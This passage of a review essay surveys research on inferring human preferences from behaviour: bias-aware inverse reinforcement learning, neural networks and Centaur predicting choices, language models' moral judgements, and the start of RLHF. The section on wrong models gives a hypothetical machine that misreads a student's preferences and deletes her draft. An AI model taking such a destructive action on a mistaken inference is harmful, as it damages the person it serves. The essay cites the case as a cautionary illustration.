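The best version of the model, in which the dot's goal occasionally changes, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. A crude rule that picked whichever goal the dot's latest move was towards reached 0.96. The two differed mainly in a few cases like the gap. In a second experiment, people saw a finished path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

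The third experiment distinguished between the explanations more clearly. Twenty-three people watched a dot take one or more routes to its goal, sometimes making the same detour from different starting points, and then predicted its route from a new place. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for a stop along the way. The correlation was 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule and −0.03 for a model with a single fixed goal.

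These correlations measure agreement with human observers, so they can't show whether the observers were right. Baker and colleagues also built into their models the assumptions that distance is a disadvantage, that the dot's moves go as intended, and that it usually picks the better move. In the first two experiments, they marked the possible goals on the screen. Someone observing real people has to think of the possible goals first, and knowledge of human nature might help most with that step.

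In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the method to goals that concern another agent, such as helping it up a hill or stopping it. Their model describes how an observer could recognise the helper in the puppet shows that psychologists use with infants. It doesn't explain why an observer would prefer the helper.

### A walker who gives in to temptation

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a woman who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started. She should have gone to that branch if she had wanted a doughnut all along, or walked on if she wanted the café, so an observer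 using the Boltzmann formula has to attribute part of her walk to chance.

Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward that is d steps away feels as if it were worth

reward / (1 + kd)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut is worth 4. She starts six steps from the café, with the nearer doughnut shop three steps away in the opposite direction. The café feels worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnut 4/4, or 1, so she sets out for the café. Four steps later she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop. The doughnut now feels worth 4, while the café, two steps away, feels worth 10/3, or 3.33, so she goes in for the doughnut.

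An observer who knows k and the value of the doughnut can infer the café's value from the woman's behaviour. She would not have set out for the café unless it was worth more than 7 to her, and she would not have stopped for the doughnut if the café was worth more than 12. She therefore prefers the café to a doughnut, even though she ate the doughnut.

The walker in this example is naive, in the economists' sense that she doesn't foresee her own weakness. A sophisticated walker foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. If that route takes eight steps, the café feels worth 10/9, or about 1.11, at the start, which is still more than the nearer doughnut.

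Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by one walker, who ate at the doughnut chain twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Their own model put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. They showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% said she preferred the café. In so small a group, that is too close to an even split to show that most people would infer this preference. Still, about half the group did not simply count meals, since that would have led them to say doughnuts.

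In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker had gone to the café before, and they judged temptation the best explanation of her walk. People who weren't given this background wrote their own explanations. They suggested more often that she hadn't known the nearer shop was open, or that she liked the second branch better, than that she was tempted. The model also ranked those two explanations above temptation. Temptation fits the walk only if the café's value is in a limited range, such as 7 to 12 in the example, whereas not knowing about the nearer shop fits many more values.

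Evans and colleagues used real people as judges, but the walkers were imaginary. Their model allowed for both kinds of error, false beliefs and impatience, and inferred which of them applied. Their formula also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted reward is what the woman wants and that the pull she feels at the shop door is a temptation. Someone who thinks her true preference is the one she has when the doughnut is in front of her would interpret the same trips differently, and observing more trips could not prove them wrong.

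### What a wrong model costs

Building an assumed bias into a system that infers rewards is risky because the assumption may be wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A machine designed to assume impatience instead might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

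In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality harms reward inference. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, each made by changing one part of the standard calculation for finding the best policy. They then used each simulated person's behaviour to infer which of 64 reward functions that person had. When they assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, the estimates could be worse than estimates made without observing any behaviour.

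That can happen because the observer becomes confident of something false. Before watching, it gives each of the 64 reward functions a probability of 1/64. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a much bigger one further on. The observer assumes that she did notice it, and concludes that the bigger reward can't be worth much more to her. The more often she does this, the lower the probability the observer gives to her true reward function.

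An approximate model of a person's bias was often good enough, though. Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one test, an observer who allowed for short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it also did better.

Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more about her preferences than a rational one, if the observer knows exactly how she is irrational. In a driving simulation, a driver with one of four preferences about things like speed had to merge into traffic. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever she preferred, but when she planned only three steps ahead, she would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Identifying which of four equally likely preferences she had takes two bits of information.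 Her behaviour supplied about one bit when she planned three steps ahead and almost none when she planned seven.

In small randomly generated worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at its most informative strength, revealed more about a simulated person's rewards than perfect rationality did. Other strengths often made inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that biases generally help. Each simulated person also had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues point out that asking real people to report their rewards wouldn't solve this problem, because a researcher would have to make assumptions about how people's biases affect their reports.

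In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of a person must be to infer that person's rewards. They proved that a small bias chosen to do the most damage can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked these results on simulated and human data.

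Under the Boltzmann formula, the effect of a small error about someone's behaviour depends on how consistently she chooses. If a woman picks the hilltop café on 99% of mornings, the observer infers that β times the difference in reward between the cafés is ln 99, or 4.6. If she picks it on 99.9999% of mornings, the figure triples to 13.8, though her behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point. When she picks it about half the time, an error of one percentage point changes the figure by only 0.04. An observer can therefore tolerate small errors about someone who wavers, but should be careful about inferring how strongly a person prefers an option she always picks.

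### Learning the mistakes as well as the wants

Shah and colleagues tried to have the machine learn the biases itself. They used a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of planning a route. They first trained the network on mazes with known rewards until it produced the same moves as the person. Then, for a maze with unknown rewards, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the estimated rewards until the network's moves matched the person's.

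The people were all simulated. There were six kinds: one planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. They moved through random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the machine received 8,000 demonstrations.

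Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. In every experiment they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes, and they tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the machine the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes and had it infer the rest. In the other, they gave it none of the true rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They built in this second assumption by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, then letting the machine adjust the network and the rewards together.

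They scored each method by planning as well as possible with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the available true reward the plan collected. They also measured how often each method predicted the person's moves after the walls changed. The last two columns of the table are for the person who planned perfectly.

| How the machine got its planner | Reward collected, average over 12 people | Reward collected, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
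|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The version with some known rewards gained most on the noisy people who discounted hyperbolically. It collected 98.8% of the available reward for the sophisticated ones and 98.5% for the naive ones, compared with 74.5% and 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption. The version that learned from a near-optimal start did about as well as the Boltzmann assumption on these people.

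But the network was an imprecise planner. For the perfect planner, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score to 98.1%, 10 to 11 points above the two learned versions. Shah and colleagues say the loss from imprecise planning dwarfs the benefit of learning, but by their figures the loss and the benefit are about the same size. Networks have also improved since 2019, so the loss may be easier to fix than the need for assumptions.

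The table's last two rows show that a method can predict people's moves well without finding out what they want. The machine with neither assumption predicted the most moves but recovered almost none of the reward, which made it the worst method for helping anybody. It could set the planner and the rewards together, so it could presumably use the rewards to store any numbers that improved its predictions, whether or not they reflected what the person wanted. The exact calculation found nearly all the reward, though it predicted only about a quarter of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

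The assumptions that made the method work were that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and that some examples come labelled with what the person wanted. Neither involved innate knowledge of human motives, but with real people, somebody has to supply the labels. Shah and colleagues justify the second assumption by pointing out that "we have strong priors about what humans are trying to optimize for". Those priors belong to the researchers, and they may be partly innate even if the machine's are not.

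### When the person sees a different world

A machine can model someone's planning correctly and still infer the wrong goals because its concepts differ from theirs. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes she knows what the lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

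They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. Ordinary IRL assumes that people plan with the true effects of their actions, so it turns any gap in their picture into a strange desire. Rane and colleagues put an upper limit on how much worse a machine might do if it ignores construals:

performance gap ≤ γ R_max D / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest difference, over all actions, between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and those the person assumes. They call the limit tight and conclude that the risk grows quickly as people look further ahead. But an upper limit shows only that the harm can't be greater, and this one can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the person mistakes one open door for a wall, so that D is 2. The limit is then 180, although no two policies in such a world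 can differ by more than 20.

Their simulation is better evidence. Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery to the coffee at a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, and she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the maze version, she reached her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. Ordinary IRL confidently inferred that she preferred the other goal. A model that inferred her construal of the maze along with her rewards got her preference right, and it did about as well as ordinary IRL when she knew about the shortcuts.

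Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. Their answers were much closer to those of the model with construals than to those of the model without them. The first question may have contributed to this match by drawing their attention to the shortcuts. The researchers again simulated the walkers and gave the model the only two construals it had to consider, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could discover a concept it lacked.

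The mazes also don't clearly separate a missing concept from a false belief, because Alice may understand what an unlocked building is but be wrong about whether this one is unlocked. The economic games in Papua New Guinea, where some players refused generous offers, are a harder case. A machine with concepts only for amounts of money could not represent the wish to avoid the obligation that comes with a gift, so it would have to learn what gifts mean there before it could learn who wants them.

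A machine can also infer the wrong preferences from people who have false beliefs about it. Gong and Zhang (*What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, 2020) consider people who judge a robot's behaviour without understanding what its actions will do. If a woman tells a robot off for taking the lift because she thinks it can climb stairs, the robot shouldn't conclude that she dislikes lifts.

### Why someone wants a thing

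People also want many things they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy, and not from watching the cousin deal with scorpions.

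De Font-Reaulx argues that a single number for how much someone values each outcome leaves out these connections. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is whatever value it has for its own sake, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she values. If the vaccination has no value for its own sake, then for Miriam

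value of vaccination = (chance of flu without it − chance of flu with it) × (value of avoiding flu)

Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to a woman who thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 6 to her. If she learns she is already immune, it is worth nothing, but a machine that had stored only the 6 would still book her vaccinations.

This criticism applies to a machine that attaches a reward to being vaccinated, but IRL doesn't have to work that way. If the machine's description of the world includes catching flu, it can attach the reward to that instead and calculate the vaccine's value from its effects. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. The harder problem, as with the dentist's patient, is that behaviour may not show whether someone values a visit for itself or for what it leads to. Miriam's reasons would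 be easier to infer if the machine could observe what she did after learning that she was immune.

The paper presents no experiment, but its argument makes the task look more manageable, because a machine that knew a few basic wants and how the world works could derive an enormous number of others, including attitudes to disasters that have never happened. The machine would still need those basic wants as a starting point, just as de Font-Reaulx could predict the cousin's view of scorpions only because he assumed that a stranger wants to stay healthy. His argument therefore makes a prior about basic human wants more valuable, but it doesn't show where a machine should get one.

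### Priors learned from other people

A machine could get such a prior by observing many people before it helps a new one. Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf described an early version of this in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), where the machine infers rewards for several related tasks together and so learns what such rewards tend to be like. Kelvin Xu and colleagues used neural networks for a similar purpose in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their machine learned from simulated demonstrations of many navigation tasks and then needed only a few demonstrations of a new one. In both cases the designers built in the assumption that the tasks have something in common, and the machine estimated what it was.

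The same approach can supply a prior about people's mistakes. In the example of the tempted walker, the observer knew that k was 1. Had it known instead that k was 0.2, it would have inferred from the same walk that the café's value was between 5.5 and 5.6, and if k were 3, between 7.6 and 28. An observer who did not know how impatient she was would learn that she preferred the café to a doughnut but not by how much. If it had already found that most people in her city have a k close to 1, it could again put the value at roughly 7 to 12.

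It could find that out only if it knew what some of those people wanted, for example because they had said so and it had reason to believe them. Watching more people doesn't remove this requirement, because a large group tends to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that everyone makes in the same direction. A Boltzmann observer who watched a thousand tempted walkers would be even surer that people prefer doughnuts. If humans share evolved biases as well as evolved motives, a machine that learns only from their behaviour is likely to have this problem whichever people it observes.

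Nigini Oliveira, Rajesh Rao, Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues applied IRL to real groups in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023). About 300 American adults, who identified as either white or Latino, played a cooking game in which they could help a disadvantaged player by giving up some of their own score. The Latino group helped more on average. The researchers trained one artificial agent on each group's behaviour, and the agent trained on the Latino group's play also helped more. The difference carried over to a new situation where the agents had to decide whether to give money to someone in need.

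This shows that IRL can pick up a difference between groups of real people without anyone describing it to the machine. But the researchers supplied the game and the choice between helping and scoring. They also treated each group's average behaviour as its values. If players in one group thought they ought to help but were too absorbed in their cooking to notice the other player, an agent trained on their play would learn to be less generous than they would want. And, as with national averages, the average for a large ethnic group is a poor guide to any one member.

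In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer groups from data instead of fixing them beforehand. Their method uses real travel decisions to learn one shared account of how well each option serves each value, and to sort people into groups that give those values different weights. Two passengers can agree on which train is faster, for example, but differ in how much they care about speed. This resembles Schwartz's survey finding that people in different places recognise much the same values but don't always rank them alike. The method is less suited to disagreements about what a value requires. For example, a son who reports his father's theft and a son who conceals it may both believe they are doing what loyalty demands.

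## Predicting human choices and moral judgements with general-purpose networks

The machines in those experiments had to infer what people wanted, and they usually did badly without suitable assumptions about how people plan. When a machine only has to predict what people will choose, researchers can test its predictions against choices they held back, and so measure how much built-in psychological theory helps. It helps a great deal when data are scarce and much less when they are plentiful.

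In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 simple two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) studied choices between gambles and found that a program combining a psychological theory with machine learning predicted them better than neural networks did, even networks with extensive training data. These results are compatible because a theory that is too crude to predict best by itself can still contain information that a network hasn't learned from the data.

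### Choosing between gambles

Gambles are convenient for such tests because researchers can generate thousands of them and assume that people prefer more money to less. A network therefore has to learn mainly how people choose, and little about what they want.

Their choices are still hard to predict. Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the bet would cost them nothing on average. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains this by saying that people distort both amounts and probabilities. In simplified form, a gamble is worth

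V = Σ π(p_i) v(x_i), summing over every outcome i

Here x_i is the amount of money, v is how good or bad that amount feels, p_i is its probability, and π is how much weight the person gives that probability. If losses feel twice as large as gains and the person weights each outcome by its actual probability, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so she refuses it. A newer theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people compare average payoffs but also use mental shortcuts, such as imagining the worst outcome or choosing whatever they are least likely to regret immediately.

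Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, an early version of the 2025 paper, describe a competition in which the top two entries both used psychological theory. Entrants trained their models on people's choices in 210 problems and predicted the choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the 20 entries used no psychological theory, and it came 16th. Its predictions were about as good as the average choice of 15 people who had faced the same problem. The equivalent figure was about 24 people for the winner, which combined BEAST with machine learning, and 23 for the runner-up, a version of BEAST without machine learning.

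A poor theory helped much less. In problems where people received no feedback, BEAST alone predicted choices as accurately as a sample of 15 people would, while the better of two versions of prospect theory was as accurate as a sample of 7.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, tested how the advantage of theory changes as data accumulate. They generated about 100,000 gambling problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each, and trained a network on the predictions. They then trained the network further on real choices, so BEAST served as a prior that this training could correct wherever people behaved differently.

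They collected 242,879 real decisions on 13,006 problems. They compared the network trained on BEAST with one that started from random settings, and scored both by mean squared error. If a network predicts that 70% of people will choose a gamble and 60% do, for example, the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the error was 0.016 for the network trained on BEAST and 0.039 for the one that started from random settings. The gap fell to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all of it, about 10,400 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947.

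The theory more than halved the error at first but made almost no difference at the end. However, only about 16 people answered each problem, so the observed percentages are rather noisy. If the remaining error of two networks was mostly noise, their scores would be nearly equal even if one modelled people's choices slightly more accurately.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, built theories into the structure of neural networks. Using 9,831 problems, they first trained a network that could learn how people value amounts of money but had to use probabilities as stated. It correctly predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of problems. A network that could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, reached 82.3%. An unconstrained network, in which the value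 of one gamble could depend on what the other offered, reached 84.8%.

The less constrained a network was, the more data it needed. The network that learned only the value of money beat every formula theorists had proposed for that value after training on about a quarter of the data (2,000 to 2,500 problems). The network that also learned to distort probabilities beat the standard versions of prospect theory with about a fifth of the data. BEAST predicted best on small amounts of data, but the unconstrained network overtook it as the data grew.

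Peterson and colleagues then used the unconstrained network to improve the theory. They built a model that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, depending on the gambles on offer. It reached 84.2% and needed less data than the unconstrained network. This suggests that existing theories had fallen behind because they were too simple, and that theorists had kept them simple partly because they had so little data to test them on.

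The networks may have learned some patterns that were specific to the experiment rather than true of people in general. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on this online data set differed from those trained on laboratory data. The online participants were unusually close to indifferent when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Thomas and colleagues attributed this to noisier choices, and a network trained on such data will learn to predict careless choices as well as preferences.

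Theory also remained useful in the 2025 study by Plonsky and colleagues, despite their large data sets. Their program could use BEAST's predictions each time it made its own, whereas the network of Bourgin and colleagues could gradually overwrite what it had learned from BEAST. That may be why theory helped in their study and made little difference in the other. Plonsky and colleagues' program also made good predictions for new kinds of experiment. Theory may therefore be most valuable when a machine has plenty of data but not about the situation it faces, as is usual for machines that act for people.

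### Imaginary accidents

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) made a similar comparison for moral decisions, using about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty driverless car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The simplest psychological model gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side and applied the Boltzmann formula. It predicted 71.9% of decisions. A version with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had 22 adjustable numbers and predicted 75.6%. A neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%. No model could have done much better than about 80%, because people who saw the same dilemma often disagreed.

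The extra flexibility helped only with a large data set. In the earlier paper *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) report that psychological models did better on data sets the size of a large laboratory experiment, but the network overtook them at around 100,000 decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues then looked for dilemmas where the network and the psychological model disagreed. In one, a car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, and it could swerve into a cat that was crossing legally. The psychological model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because its penalties for swerving and for breaking the law outweighed the extra value it gave her over the cat. The network predicted 80%, and the true figure was 78%. People evidently put humans before animals even when the human is crossing illegally. Nobody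 had given the network this principle. The researchers added it and many others to the psychological model, which raised that model's accuracy to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

However, the network's inputs gave the number of girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and other characters on each side, so it didn't have to learn that a girl and an old woman are different sorts of person, or that the difference might matter. The researchers who designed the website had already picked out the features they expected people to care about.

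### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A language model can learn such concepts from text. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) fine-tuned language models on only about a thousand choice problems, with the gambles described in words. These models predicted people's choices better than models that incorporated BEAST. A thousand problems are far too few to train a network from random settings, so the language models must have learned much of what they needed from their earlier training on text.

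In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict human choices across much of experimental psychology. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model on them. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of that number. To predict a choice, the resulting model, also called Centaur, reads a description of the experiment and everything the participant has done in it so far.

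Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people who were not in its training data, then on experiments that were not in it. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the answer a person chose (the geometric mean, calculated from the reported errors).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
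| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | not tested |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. The three-option task was new, although Centaur had trained on similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic questions, which came from a law school admission test, were the furthest from its training. Questions on that test usually have five options, so an even guess would give each answer a 20% probability. Centaur predicted participants' logic answers no better than chance, unless participants also had to answer questions of another kind. Binz and colleagues report good results on six further tasks, one of which involved moral decisions.

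Llama had no special training on human choices, but it predicted them almost as well as psychological models designed for particular tasks, and better than those models when the number of options changed. Some of its accuracy must come from the participant's earlier choices in the prompt, because people often repeat their choices.

In one study of economic games, participants had to guess how either a person or an artificial player would act. Centaur predicted the people's actions correctly 64% of the time but the artificial players' actions only 35% of the time, and the human participants showed the same pattern. Centaur had therefore learned to predict that other players would behave like human beings. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this expectation in humans to evolution, but Centaur must have learned it from data.

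### What Centaur has learned

Critics doubt that Centaur's good predictions show that it works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave it a memory test in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, and it recalled strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still tended to give the answers people had given under the original instructions. It may therefore be relying partly on statistical patterns in the answers.

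*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the spaceship task, in which a player chooses one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other one. Suppose the player picks the red ship, lands on the blue ship's usual planet, and finds treasure. She will choose red again if she repeats whatever paid off, but switch to blue if she considers where the ships usually go. People use both strategies to different degrees, and Centaur reproduces this mixture. But according to the paper, Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating a ship by where it leads.

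*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, since the same method could be fitted to any behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for a machine that only has to forecast choices. The mechanism behind those choices matters again if the machine is meant to help. A player who returns to the red ship out of habit might be grateful for a reminder that blue is the better bet, but the reminder would be wrong if she returns because she has worked out that red is better.

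### Moral judgements in words

In most studies of language models and morality, researchers ask a model for its own judgement rather than for a prediction of someone else's. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with a sample of Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice on the same dilemma when the question was reworded to swap the meanings of yes and no. Cheung and colleagues suspect that these biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, a model's judgements may differ from people's even where its training text reflects people's judgements well.

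Earlier results had looked better. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. This is impressive but easier to achieve than it sounds, because a rater who only separates serious crimes from good deeds will agree with most people about most of the scenarios.

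In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in moral scenarios to alter their meaning. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. People's ratings changed much more than those of the models, which included Centaur. The models seem to have relied partly on how closely a scenario resembled others. A machine that acts for people would often need to notice such differences, since a small detail can turn a favour into an insult.

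Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was the first well-known attempt to train a language model specifically on moral judgements. They fine-tuned it on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is fine, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. People who checked its answers agreed with about 92% of them. But members of the public found that it approved of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. Delphi had learned that pleasant consequences usually make an act better, but not which acts they can't excuse.

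### Values far from the training text

The average judgement that a model matches is usually that of Americans or other Westerners. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with large cross-cultural data sets. The models most resembled people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and the resemblance fell sharply as cultural distance from those societies grew. The reported correlation was −0.70, so distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation in resemblance across populations.

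That measures the answers a model gives by default, which can understate what it has learned about other countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national surveys. By default, all five answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then asked each model to answer as someone from a particular country would. With GPT-4 and later models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but it didn't help for the rest. So some of the models' apparent ignorance came from not specifying whose views they should give.

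Designers should not always want a model to match a population more closely. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' answers with the World Values Survey and with human rights declarations. BLOOM and Qwen's answers were less Western than the other models' but somewhat more likely to conflict with human rights, especially on the equality of men and women. A model that accurately reproduces a country's majority view of a wife's duties may be a poor guide to what wives there want.

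GPT-4o and Llama-3, among the newest models in these comparisons, date from 2024. Later models may well predict distant populations better. But if they learn about people from text, they will still be at a disadvantage with societies that have little writing online, which are also the societies where the researchers have the least data to test them on.

### Human structure in the data

The results are strong evidence that a learner doesn't need innate human motives to predict human choices. A network has no hunger, family or fear of death, yet with enough data it can predict people's choices in gambles, games and moral dilemmas at least as well as most theories psychologists have designed for these tasks.

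A network that predicts human choices may still depend partly on human nature. A language model is trained on millions of passages in which people say why they did something, what they hoped for and what they regretted. A sentence such as "she took the longer road because she couldn't face her brother" gives a motive that an observer might not guess from years of watching her drive. Writers could describe motives so well because they had them, and readers could understand because they had similar ones. If Tooby and Cosmides are right about human nature, it shaped much of this text, and the network has learned from its effects.

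A language model is in the position of their cryptographer, who knows from other messages what to expect. The findings of Atari and colleagues are consistent with this. If the models had extracted a universal human nature and could work out the rest from local conditions, they should do nearly as well in societies that their training text rarely covers. Their default answers do not show this, although a fair test would have to describe the conditions in such societies and ask the models for predictions about them.

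We can't infer much from the success of language models about how much is innate in children, because infants can't read. For engineers, it means they can build a machine that predicts people without first writing down a theory of human motives, provided that people have already written enough about themselves.

### Predicting a mistake

Even a perfect prediction of a person's choice does not show which part of it the person would want a helper to respect. Suppose a woman refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 because losses feel twice as bad to her as equal gains feel good. In prospect theory, the bet has a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, so the theory correctly predicts that she will refuse. If someone offered her a hundred such bets and she judged each one separately, she would refuse them all. Accepting them all would gain her $2,500 on average, with less than a 2%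 chance of an overall loss.

A machine that treats her dislike of losses as something she wants it to respect should turn down all hundred bets for her. A machine that treats it as a mistake should accept them. Both predict her choices equally well, so those choices can't settle the split between planner and reward. The switching model of Peterson and colleagues offers a hint, since it needed a strong dislike of losses for some gambles but not others. A want that changes with the wording or range of the options looks more like a quirk of calculation. But drawing that conclusion already requires a normative assumption, and someone could reply that losses really do matter more in some situations.

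In a follow-up experiment to the Moral Machine, Agrawal and colleagues asked people to choose between saving a human and saving a dog. People saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other humans. Adding a special rule for criminals to the model improved its predictions. A car company that copied the improved model would build this rule into its cars. Some participants might defend the rule and others might be ashamed to learn that they had followed it, but their choices would be the same.

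## Learning from human feedback when people disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The language model is therefore trained to fit anything the reward model has learned about the raters, including their carelessness. The method also has to combine the choices of people who want different things into one set of scores.

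### What each step assumes about people

Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers assumed that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula 90% of the time and choose at random the other 10%, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

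A language model acquires assumptions about people before anyone gives it feedback. Developers first train it on text, so it learns what people care about from those who wrote a lot, on the subjects they chose to write about.

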